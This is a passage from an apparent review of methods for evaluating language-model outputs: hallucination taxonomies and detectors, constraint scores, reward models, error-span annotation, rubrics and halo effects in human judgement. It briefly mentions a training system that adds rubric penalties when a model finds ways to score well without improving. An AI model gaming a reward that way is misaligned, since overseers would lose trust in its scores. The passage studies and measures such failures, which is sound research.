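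Xu and colleagues blame the missed factual errors mainly on the detector's limited knowledge. When they added relevant Wikipedia passages to its input, F1 rose from 26.9 to 52.2 on factual inference errors and from 81.5 to 98.0 on fabricated entities, but only from 35.9 to 37.8 on factual recall errors. One model can therefore look for all 11 kinds of error, but it needs different evidence for different kinds. It can tell from the prompt that a reply is too long, but it needs factual knowledge to tell that a named scientist never existed.

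A detector could ignore the categories if they matter less than catching the errors. Xu and colleagues trained a version of HAD-14B that only decides whether an output contains a hallucination, then marks and corrects it. It scored 87.77% on their own test, slightly below the version trained with categories, but did better on three of six outside tests. It scored 92.37% against 86.65% on question answering, and 84.63% against 81.36% on one set of summaries. On FaithBench, the other summarisation test, its balanced accuracy was 57.74% against 51.85%, where guessing would get 50%. The version with categories did better on the other three tests, so training on categories does not clearly help or hurt overall.

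All six outside tests used yes/no labels, so they don't show whether the detector can identify the category of an error that a model made naturally.

The main test also can't show how the detector handles several errors at once, because GPT-4o had to insert exactly one and the checking rules excluded outputs with any other fault. For a broken requirement, the rules required the rest of the output to agree with the prompt and with general knowledge. "Award-winning" breaks a requirement by adding something unsupported, so it doesn't fit those rules neatly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real outputs often contain several errors, some of them overlapping. They suggest splitting an output into smaller units first, but that wouldn't help when one word has two faults.

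Some taxonomies allow several labels for the same answer. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) gives the example of an answer that is meant to describe Joe Biden's record in office but says he raised tariffs on China during Donald Trump's term. The survey labels it both a logical inconsistency and a faithfulness hallucination, because the answer contradicts itself and doesn't do what the user asked.

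### Ignoring the prompt as "intent hallucination"

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, focus on failures that a fact-checker would miss. They use the term *intent hallucination* for a reply that leaves out part of the user's request or responds to something that the request didn't contain, whether or not its facts are right. Their example of an omission is a request for three Spanish explorers who sailed around the world, to which GPT-4o answered with Ferdinand Magellan, who was Portuguese. (They call the answer factually accurate. In fact, Magellan died partway round, which shows how easily a broken constraint and a false claim can come together.)

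Their method, the Constraint Score, uses an LLM to split the request into separate constraints and judge whether the reply meets each one. Apart from the word "hallucination", this is much like scoring with a rubric. Constraints on subject, action, place and time are "mandatory" and have a weight of 3. Quantities and qualifiers are "important" and have a weight of 2. Everything else, including exclusions, is "optional" and has a weight of 1. The score is

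$$\text{CS} = 10 \times \frac{3s_m + 2s_i + s_o}{3n_m + 2n_i + n_o}$$

where $n$ is the number of constraints of each type and $s$ is the number that the reply meets. A score of 9 or more indicates strong adherence, and 7 or less suggests a major intent hallucination.

The Lind prompt might have three mandatory constraints (be about Mara Lind, give her occupation, give her birthplace), two important ones (one sentence, at most 12 words) and one optional one (no other facts). The weights add up to 14. The reply without a birthplace loses 3 points and scores 7.9, and the two-sentence reply loses 2 and scores 8.6. The "award-winning" reply loses only 1 and scores 9.3, which counts as strong adherence. Without "using only" in the prompt, the invented award probably wouldn't have lowered the score. The score measures adherence reasonably well but added content poorly.

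Hao and colleagues also built FaithQA, a set of 20,068 questions. Some test for omission by asking for factual lists, stories or poems that meet several constraints. The rest test for what the authors call misinterpretation, using prompts that refer to several documents, one of which is missing. The model should point this out. To save money, the authors tested seven models on a random sample of the questions. All seven are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

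| Task | GPT-4o: perfect replies | GPT-4o: mean score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: perfect replies | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lists | 49% | 8.62 | 37% | 6.73 |
| Stories | 38% | 7.99 | 34% | 7.64 |
| Poems | 40% | 8.29 | 60% | 9.02 |
| Judging a response, one text missing | 9% | 5.73 | 29% | 5.92 |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12% | 6.83 | 15% | 7.15 |
| Summarising three articles, one missing | 6% | 7.60 | 9% | 7.87 |

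The last row shows how a weighted average can hide a serious failure. GPT-4o handled the missing article perfectly only 6% of the time, but its mean score was 7.60. More constraints usually meant fewer perfect replies, but Llama 3 70B did better on the harder history questions than on the easier ones.

The best evidence for a broad definition comes from the factual lists. Hao and colleagues checked the facts in replies that broke at least one constraint. Between 14% and 98% of these flawed replies were factually accurate, depending on the model and topic, so a detector that only checks facts can miss many bad answers. Within both the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, the larger model's flawed replies were *less* often accurate, so a fact-checker should catch more of them. Hao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fact-checking is less effective for larger models.

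The Constraint Score also matched human scores much better than an LLM's direct rating from 1 to 10, with a mean squared error of 0.50 against 4.72 on 1,000 replies. But the human graders had to split each request into constraints and calculate a Constraint Score themselves, so the result shows only that an LLM can apply the method much as people do. People might judge replies differently if they weren't told to use it.

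Some of the errors in FaithQA weren't deceptive. When asked for a factual list, models often admitted that an answer might not meet all the conditions and then gave it anyway. When an article was missing, they sometimes openly made up a hypothetical one. Both are poor replies, but the user can see what happened, and it is debatable whether they should be called hallucinations.

### The dispute over the definition

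Critics of the broad usage think that "hallucination" now covers too many kinds of failure to be a measure of anything in particular. Researchers do define it differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers on text generation with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% defined it as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible error, 21% as text unfaithful to its context and 4% as an inconsistency within one response.

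These differences make results hard to combine. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, found five types of hallucination in the studies they reviewed, including accurate answers to the wrong question and breaches of ethical norms. They couldn't estimate how common each type was, because the studies used incompatible definitions, prompts and subject areas. They also classify broken constraints as logical inconsistency, while Xu and colleagues classify them as inconsistency with the instructions. So two broad taxonomies may not produce comparable counts, even if their subtypes are similar.

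Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to Huang and colleagues' factuality branch. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the prompt or with the model's training data, and treat truth as a separate matter. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, "Tokyo" is wrong, but they don't count it as a hallucination because the model has accurately reported what it learned. If a document in the prompt says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and the user asks what the document says, they count "Paris" as a hallucination, even though the Games did take place there.

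Their practical reason is that the two problems need different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is unsure prevents invention but doesn't teach it anything new, while giving it up-to-date documents can correct outdated knowledge. The drawback is that outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. HalluLens addresses this by testing models on Wikipedia articles, which most have presumably seen, and on things that don't exist, which none can have seen.

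*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a single definition, but a narrower one than Xu and colleagues' taxonomy. It asks evaluators to specify a *reference world* (what counts as true for the task), what the model can see of it, and which source wins when sources conflict. The reference world is the document for a summary and the real world for a trivia question. An output counts as a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that is false under those rules. The definition covers both faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy, but it explicitly excludes cases where the model gets its facts right and ignores the user's goal.

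Their definition doesn't automatically cover added content either. In one of their examples, a model invents a population for the fictional country of Freedonia, and they mark the claim "unknown" rather than false. "Award-winning" would also be unknown, unless the evaluator counts anything missing from the source as false. The table shows how the three definitions would probably apply to four cases.

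| Case | Xu and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Award-winning" architect | Yes | Yes | Only if the source counts as complete |
| Two sentences instead of one | Yes | No clear place | No |
| "Tokyo", from outdated training data | Yes | No | Yes, if judged against the world today |
| "Paris", when the document says Mars | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the document takes priority |

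A model's hallucination rate could change a great deal depending on how hallucination is defined, even if its outputs stay the same. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures".

### Whether subtypes are enough

Defenders of the broad term can answer that subtypes preserve all these distinctions, so a missing birthplace and an invented award can share a heading without being treated alike. Liu and colleagues defend their own, narrower grouping in a similar way. They answer the objection that each task needs its own engineering by arguing that a common framework explains why remedies differ. Retrieving documents helps with factual questions because it gives the model more of the reference world, but it does little for code execution, where the relevant facts are the state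 of the program.

Treating all three kinds of error as hallucination works well as long as researchers report the subtypes, but many don't. Kim and colleagues found that most papers measured a single undifferentiated error rate. Of the 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did.

Their experiments show that a single rate can hide differences between wrong answers. They tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions without any source to consult. For every wrong answer, they reworded the question, changed the instructions and varied how the model picked its words. If any variant produced the right answer, they called the error a *semantic illusion*. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a *confabulation*. If none did but the model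 expressed uncertainty at least once, they counted the case as expressed uncertainty, not as hallucination.

At first, confabulations made up 36% of the errors and expressed uncertainty made up 2%. With an added instruction that allowed the models to answer "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Semantic illusions barely changed, from 62% to 64%. The instruction added no knowledge to the models, but a hallucination rate that excluded expressed uncertainty would have fallen by about a third.

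Some kinds of error were also easier to correct than others. Without that instruction, seven existing uncertainty-based methods corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. A developer who knew only the overall rate couldn't tell whether rewording the question was likely to help or whether the model needed new information.

These experiments distinguish between kinds of factual error, and don't compare factual errors with broken instructions or omissions. But if a single error rate is misleading even when it counts only wrong answers to trivia questions, a rate that also counts broken length limits and missing birthplaces is unlikely to be clearer.

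Subtypes also depend on accurate labels, and HAD-14B was poor at recognising broken requirements even when each output had only one fault. A company that just wants to hold back bad replies may need only a yes/no detector. Developers who want to repair the system need a separate count for each subtype and a way to give one phrase two labels. They are then scoring the errors separately, so calling them all hallucinations makes little practical difference.

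## The case for an overall score or a list of requirements instead

Every scheme so far starts from a fixed list of error categories, and any such list has gaps. GEM's raters had no criterion for a reply that used two sentences instead of one. A longer list would cover that fault, but probably not an unsuitably cold tone in a condolence letter that is grammatical, follows its prompt and invents nothing. Some evaluators avoid the problem by asking for one judgement of the whole output. Others write a new list of requirements for each prompt.

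### One judgement of the whole output

People often know which of two replies they prefer before they can say what is wrong with the other. An overall judgement can reflect anything that matters in a particular case, including faults nobody thought to name. To reach it, the person judging also has to weigh different faults against each other, such as a clumsy sentence against a missing fact. Overall judgements are easy to collect, and developers can train a model on them.

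The best-known example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labelers, to rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each reply a single number $r$ such that

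$$P(\text{labeler prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If reply A's $r$ is 1 higher than reply B's, the model predicts that a labeler would prefer A about 73% of the time. OpenAI then trained the language model to write replies with a high $r$. This training needs one number per reply, and rankings provide it without anyone deciding how many grammatical slips are as bad as one invented claim.

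The labelers also rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered a set of yes/no questions about it. These included whether the output failed to follow the correct instruction or task, whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and whether it contained a hallucination. Hallucination here meant made-up information in a task like summarisation. Most of the other questions concerned harmful or inappropriate content, and none were about grammar. Because each question had its own answer, a labeler who saw "award-winning" in a reply about Mara Lind could have recorded both a broken constraint and a hallucination.

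Preferences were OpenAI's main measure of success. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't show what improved. The yes/no answers showed that InstructGPT kept to explicit constraints more often, missed the task less often and made up less. OpenAI cited these results, not the preferences, as evidence that the new model was more reliable and easier to control.

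An overall preference also depends on what labelers have been told to value. OpenAI asked labelers to put helpfulness first when it collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. These instructions shaped how labelers traded off the criteria, and the preference figures alone don't show that trade-off. Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, or 77% in a second group whose judgements OpenAI didn't use for training. Both rates are well above the 50% expected by chance, but they leave a lot of disagreement with no record of its cause.

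Broad judgements can be hard to make, too. OpenAI at first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but answering required too much speculation about how people would use the output. OpenAI therefore replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content.

### Error spans without error types

Machine translation researchers usually do detailed evaluation with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained annotators mark each error, choose its type from a fixed list and grade its severity. As a compromise, *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the marking and the severity but drops the types. Under this method (ESA), annotators mark each faulty stretch as minor or major, use a special tag for omissions, and then rate the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still in view.

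Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the list of error types used in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), mainly because of cost. Trained MQM annotators can charge twice as much as translators or bilingual speakers, and for some languages there may be none available. ESA was also quicker. The average annotator's median time per paragraph was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. Without a list of types, annotators can also mark faults that the list would have left out.

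Another reason Kocmi and colleagues asked for an overall rating is that a score calculated from the marks depends on the length of the text. The usual MQM formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a text twice as long with the same rate of errors gets twice the penalty. One mistake can also produce two marks. A German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for entering data, which splits into two parts in that sentence, and the annotator marked both. Someone rating the whole segment can treat this as a single mistake.

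The researchers tested ESA on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and a human translator. ESA and a new round of MQM each put 94.9% of the pairs in the same order as an earlier, very thorough MQM evaluation. Scores calculated from the ESA marks alone did worse than the annotators' own ratings. Recording error types therefore didn't make MQM better than the cheaper ESA at ranking these systems.

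To check the annotators, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower rating 86% of the time, but marked the damaged words only 56% of the time. For MQM annotators, the figures were 78% and 76%. An overall rating can apparently reflect an error that the annotator never marked, which helps with ranking but doesn't show a developer where the error is.

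The paper's figures don't really show that error types are also too unreliable to keep. When MQM annotators repeated their work two months later, they marked at least part of the same stretch again in only 29.3% of cases. They marked it with the same type in 18.9% of cases and with the same severity in 16.9%. ESA keeps severity and drops type, even though severity was slightly less stable. Most of the inconsistency was over whether there was an error at all.

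Kocmi and colleagues accept that ESA doesn't break errors down by type. They say it is meant for evaluation, not diagnosis, and that researchers can classify the marked spans later if needed. The field has partly followed them. In one task at WMT (2025), the main machine translation conference, entrants had to predict the location and severity of errors but not their type, and the organisers used both MQM and ESA annotations as the correct answers.

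### A separate list for each prompt

Supporters of rubrics agree that fixed categories leave out much of what matters, but they want to know why an output got its score. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of rubric. In the most fine-grained, every item is a yes/no question about the output.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test medical advice, is one of the largest examples. According to the survey, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 items for 5,000 conversations, just under ten per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the physicians came from 60 countries. Most items are specific to one conversation. If a user has chest pain, for example, an item might reward a response that tells them to call an ambulance.

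Physicians gave each item between −10 and 10 points. Positive items describe what a good response does, and negative items describe mistakes, such as recommending a dangerous dose. An LLM judge decides whether the response meets each item. A response that meets a negative item has made that mistake and loses points. The response's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible total. Each item belongs to one of five groups, including accuracy, completeness and instruction following, so an evaluator can still calculate separate scores for different kinds of failure.

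Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source tool that uses nearly the same formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the output meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The clipping turns negative totals into 0.

A 15-point rubric for the Lind prompt might give 5 points for saying she is an architect, 5 for saying she was born in Oslo, 3 for using one sentence and 2 for using at most 12 words. It might take off 6 for stating a fact the prompt didn't supply.

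| Fault in the reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Lind are" | 15 | 1.00 |
| Two sentences | 12 | 0.80 |
| No birthplace | 10 | 0.67 |
| "Award-winning" | 9 | 0.60 |
| "Lawyer" for "architect" | 4 | 0.27 |

The ungrammatical reply gets full marks because the rubric has no item for grammar. The "lawyer" reply loses 11 points because it leaves out a required fact and states an unsupported one. The "award-winning" reply scored higher than the two-sentence reply and the one without a birthplace under Hao and colleagues' weights, but now scores lower than both, only because unsupported facts carry more weight.

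Good items take a lot of work to write. For *GIM*, a benchmark of reasoning problems, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) required each item to test one thing and to make sense without the reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" is acceptable, but "Calculates the length of side AB" is not, because the judge would have to know the right length. The items for a problem also had to cover everything without overlapping, which would rule out the double penalty for "lawyer". Most problems had a rubric, with a median of six items. Each problem took about 11 hours of expert time, including writing and checking it.

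A list of requirements lets a developer see which ones an output failed. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write peer reviews of ten scientific papers, which an LLM judge scored on a ten-item rubric. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47. A second model then rewrote the instruction once, using the list of failed items, and the score rose to 0.85. Reviews written with expert-curated instructions scored 0.82, which is not clearly different. The improved reviews still contained some factual errors, even though one rubric item penalised misrepresenting the paper.

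### Agreement on the items and their weights

Judges still disagree about yes/no items, even though these look easier to judge than a score out of seven. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 items in total. Experts had weighted each item from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, applied every item to reports from three systems.

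| Item weight | Judgements by each judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |
| All | 2,793 | 78.5% | 0.532 |

The judges agreed least on the optional details, where mistakes matter least. But they agreed no better on core findings than on supporting points, and kappa was only 0.314 on the core items for the highest-scoring system. In three quarters of the disagreements, Gemini passed an item that Claude failed. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions. Neither judge is among the strongest models now, and newer ones may agree more.

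The judges disagreed on 27.9% of the items that called for critical analysis, such as assessing a method's limitations, but on about 14–15% of those that asked for a list or for depth. This suggests that a rubric works best for requirements a judge can check without much interpretation, although few items asked for a list or for depth.

The weights can also be wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential items. Under such a rubric, a response could fail the most important requirement and still score well. However, an LLM playing five expert personas decided which items were essential, so the finding shows only that an LLM and the human experts disagreed about priorities.

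Chen, Han and colleagues are enthusiastic about rubrics but conclude that some of their limits are inherent. They cite a proof that, for any fixed and finite set of criteria, some true measure of quality is uncorrelated with the resulting scores. The proof shows only that such a measure exists, not that anyone cares about it. It also applies at least as much to fixed error categories as to rubrics, and it is a reason to write new items for each task.

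They also conclude that rubrics are better at separating poor outputs from acceptable ones than good outputs from excellent ones, because several strong outputs may meet every item. Badly written rubrics can also be worse than none. When GPT-4o judged outputs with rubrics that an LLM had generated without much care, its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 55.6% to 42.9%.

The survey's best evidence for an overall judgement comes from JudgmentBench, a set of expert legal tasks. Scores from rubrics had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the actual order of quality, while direct comparisons between pairs of outputs reached 0.908. Better rubric items might narrow the gap. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept only the items on which LLM judges usually agreed, and agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench rose from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. But judges can agree on whether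 an output meets each item and still get the overall order wrong if the items don't capture what makes legal work good.

### Inventions that nobody listed

Rubrics work well for checking adherence and omissions because the prompt determines what an output has to do. An evaluator can write down in advance that a reply must mention Oslo and stay within 12 words. Rubrics work less well for added content. A model might invent an award, a degree from Paris or a famous bridge for Lind, and nobody can write an item for every possibility.

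Leaving such items out matters because, as Chen, Han and colleagues warn, listing what judges should look for also permits them to ignore everything else. Gaps are also hard to spot. When Aich and colleagues deleted half the items from rubrics written by experts, the remaining items looked just as essential on average. An automatic filter such as *CalibratedRubric* can select the most useful items from a pool of candidates, but the paper acknowledges that it can't recover anything missing from the pool.

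The simplest solution is a general item, like the one in the Lind rubric that takes off 6 points for any unsupported fact. Similarly, a sample rubric in *Autorubric* for an essay on the Industrial Revolution gives up to 80 points for causes, effects, structure and the role of Britain, and takes off 15 for errors. An essay that does everything required but contains errors scores 65/80, or 0.81. The error item is a yes/no question, so the score is the same whether the essay contains one error or twenty.

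A general item is also harder to judge than a specific one. A judge can check for Oslo by finding one word, but has to examine every statement in the output to check that nothing is unsupported. LLM judges may also be worse at noticing surplus material than missing material. In a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too verbose. This is slight evidence, because there were only 14 verbose replies and a verbose reply needn't contain anything invented.

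The more thorough solution is to split the whole text into separate claims and check each one. Chen, Han and colleagues describe two methods that come closer to this. *Implicit Error Counting* reverses the usual rubric by having the judge list what the output got wrong, which helps when a task has many acceptable answers. *JADE* keeps a fixed set of evaluation skills but checks the output claim by claim instead of item by item.

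Either solution brings back a fixed category. "States no unsupported facts" is essentially GEM's No-Additions criterion and would be the same for every prompt that asks for nothing beyond the source. A separate list of requirements for each prompt can replace general criteria for adherence, but probably not for added content.

### Naming errors after reading the outputs

Supporters of rubrics can reply that the list doesn't have to be finished in advance. An evaluator can read a sample of outputs and add items for the errors they find. The survey describes a research system, DR Tulu, that does this during training, adding negative items when the model finds ways to score well without improving.

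Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, start without a list of error types. They take outputs that did badly on a task's usual metric and give an LLM each one with its prompt and a correct answer. The LLM describes the single most important problem in its own words. It then goes through these descriptions one at a time and either assigns each to an existing error type or creates and names a new one. The final report lists the error types with a count for each.

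One task was to rewrite rude sentences politely. GPT-4o's report listed the error types "Extraneous Commentary Inclusion", "Tone Modification Through Omission" and "Language Preservation Failure", the last for replies in English that should have been in Russian. These correspond to added content, omission and failure of adherence. This is some evidence that the broad distinctions reflect real differences between errors, though it is only one task, and GPT-4o had presumably learned about such distinctions in training. The report also included a type for refusals, which has no equivalent in GEM's criteria.

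The researchers compared GPT-4o's explanations with their own for 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets. GPT-4o identified the same problem in 66.3% of cases, with rates from 94.1% for turning sentences into a formal code to 19.0% for questions from a lifestyle forum. It grouped the errors much less reliably. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.73 on artificial data but only 0.14 on real errors. A developer could use such a report for ideas about what to check, but shouldn't rely on its counts.

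Some of GPT-4o's mistakes confused one kind of error with another. In one case, a reply gave Cristiano Ronaldo's name in English instead of Russian, so a program searching for the expected Russian answer didn't find it. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the reply about Instagram's own account. Extra words can't stop a program from finding a name, so GPT-4o had reported an error of language as one of added content.

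The method is also likely to miss many inventions, because it only examines outputs that have failed. On some of the datasets, an output counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, so a reply with the right answer and an invented award would pass and never reach the LLM. When a failed output has several faults, the LLM reports only one. Chirkova and colleagues excluded such outputs from their test, so their accuracy figures don't cover replies that both break an instruction and invent a fact. An evaluator can use the method to find new rubric items, but still has to check every claim in every output for inventions.

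## Whether human annotators can keep the criteria apart

Separate scores are worth collecting only if annotators can judge one thing at a time. This has long been in doubt. Carroll's raters in 1966 gave closely matching scores for intelligibility and fidelity, and the organisers of a translation competition had the same problem forty years later.

### Adequacy and fluency in 2007

*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) describes a competition in which more than 100 people judged translations between English and four other languages. In one task, judges scored each translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy and for fluency. The two sets of scores were so highly correlated that the organisers thought the distinction "might be false".

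Judges also disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.226 for adequacy and 0.250 for fluency, compared with 0.373 when they ranked several translations of the same sentence. When one judge scored the same translation twice, the two adequacy scores matched only 57.4% of the time. Ranking was quicker, at 20 seconds a sentence instead of 26, and the organisers suggested using it in place of the two scales.

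This is weaker evidence against separate scores than it looks. Judges gave both scores in the same task with a correct translation on the screen, whereas fluency raters in the ARPA trials couldn't see one. The instructions didn't explain how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors separate a 3 from a 4. The correlations also compared whole systems, and better systems tend to do better on both.

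Many of the translations were also bad in both ways. One translation of a German question about the US occupation of Iraq began "The United States can maintain its employment when it the Iraqi people". The word for "occupation" is wrong and the sentence is ungrammatical, so an accurate judge would give it low marks on both scales. Denkowski (2010) notes that annotators have trouble getting any meaning from very disfluent translations.

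Criteria are often less closely related in other tasks. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares human scores from several kinds of text generation and finds that most pairs of criteria correlate below 0.5. It cites a correlation of 0.69 between adequacy and fluency in translation.

### Three explanations for correlated scores

Scores may correlate because of a halo effect. They may also correlate because the definitions overlap, so that one fault properly counts under two criteria, as "award-winning" does in the Lind reply. Or the errors themselves may occur together, as they did in the Iraq translation.

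Definitions can overlap badly. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination. One evaluation used a score of 1 for outputs containing anything incorrect, with the note that "gibberish also gets this". Hallucination scores under that definition will correlate with fluency scores however careful the annotators are.

Researchers sometimes diagnose a halo effect from correlations alone. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rate 200 conversations about films on 18 criteria. Scores on many of the criteria rose and fell together, which the researchers call a strong halo effect. But one of the most closely correlated groups was satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase. Someone who is satisfied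 with a recommender has good reason to want to use it again, so these scores should correlate even without a halo.

Low correlations can mislead too, because noisy scores don't correlate well with anything. If the rating errors on two criteria are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the texts. In Müller and colleagues' data, the averaged scores had a reliability of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness. Even if the two were perfectly related, their scores would correlate at only about 0.53. The five criteria that stood apart from the rest, including humanness and rapport, were also among the least reliable, so they may just be noisier.

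To tell the three explanations apart, an evaluator has to change only one property of a text and tell annotators that the change doesn't count towards the other criteria. For example, the evaluator could change "is" to "are" in an accurate sentence about Lind and ask annotators to score its accuracy, ignoring grammar. A lower accuracy score would then point to a halo effect. The table shows the results expected under each explanation, for this design and some simpler ones.

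| Design | Halo effect | Overlapping definitions | Errors that occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate the scores | High correlation | High correlation | High correlation |
| Use different annotators for each criterion | Lower correlation | Still high | Still high |
| Change one property only | Other scores move | Other scores move | Other scores stay the same |
| Change one property and tell annotators to ignore it elsewhere | Other scores move | Other scores stay the same | Other scores stay the same |

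Assigning each criterion to a different annotator only partly removes the halo effect. It prevents one score from influencing the next, but an annotator who scores only accuracy still has to read any clumsy sentences and may trust their facts less as a result.

Statistical adjustment is an option when nobody can edit the texts. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used a model that accounts for an essay's general quality, the rater's strictness and the difficulty of each criterion, then measured how strongly the remaining variation in the scores was correlated. When LLM judges and trained human raters scored essays from the same tests, there was no credible evidence that the LLM judges showed more halo. They had seemed to show at least as much in a first comparison, but the two groups had scored essays from different tests. The model estimates an essay's quality from the same ratings,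 so if every rater shares a mistaken impression, it counts as quality and not as halo.

### Ten error types and a swapped prompt

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) came close to the strictest of these designs. They began with ten yes/no questions about errors. Fluency corresponds to validity, while formatting, relevance and refusal mostly concern adherence. Factuality means truth in the world, and inconsistency means misrepresenting or changing information from the request. The other four are repetition, self-contradiction, harmfulness and "scope", which covers a chatbot acting like a person or offering to do things it can't.

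The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote responses, and the researchers added human-written ones, for a total of 900 outputs. One group of crowd workers looked for the ten errors. A different group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Each output received four annotations of each kind.

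Agreement, measured by AC1 on a sample with extra annotations, ranged from 0.64 for factuality to 0.94 for refusal. Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference to refusals being obvious, while checking facts takes effort. But AC1 can also be high because an error is rare. It has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of outputs that annotators mark. Two annotators who each mark 5% of outputs at random would get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90. Refusals occurred in at most 3.3% of any model's outputs, so their AC1 of 0.94 is probably due partly to their rarity.

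The researchers then used a regression to predict the overall scores from the error labels. Each error's weight is the expected drop in the overall score when that error is present. Six of the ten errors had some weight. Refusal had the largest weight, and factuality and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four errors were so rare that the regression could hardly have detected their effect.

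In the swapped-prompt test, the researchers take two prompts and the same model's response to each, then put one response under the other prompt. Annotators might see instructions for making sloe gin below a request to summarise a news story. They should mark the response down for irrelevance and inconsistency with the request, but not for factuality or self-contradiction, because its wording hasn't changed.

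They marked it down for all four. Repetition, refusal and formatting were unaffected, as they should have been, so annotators kept some criteria separate.

Annotators were instructed to judge factuality regardless of what the request said, and to judge each error separately where possible. The instructions included an example of a response with correct but irrelevant information, which annotators should still pass on factuality and self-contradiction. Unclear definitions are therefore not a good explanation for this result. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators decided early on that the response was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

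The factuality result could also arise because the wrong prompt changes what a sentence seems to mean. "It holds 1.7 litres" may be true of a kettle, but under a prompt about a lawnmower, "it" seems to mean the lawnmower, which makes the sentence false. The self-contradiction result is better evidence of a halo, since whether a text contradicts itself rarely depends on the prompt. The test is also an extreme case, because a response to the wrong prompt fails completely. A small slip like "Lind are" might have little or no effect on other scores.

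### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects the error labels. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, and collected 1,500 outputs. Because the instructions could also change how many errors the models made, the researchers labelled a sample of 300 outputs themselves for comparison. The table gives the share of outputs marked with each error, leaving out refusals.

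| Instruction to the model | Factuality: crowd | Factuality: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
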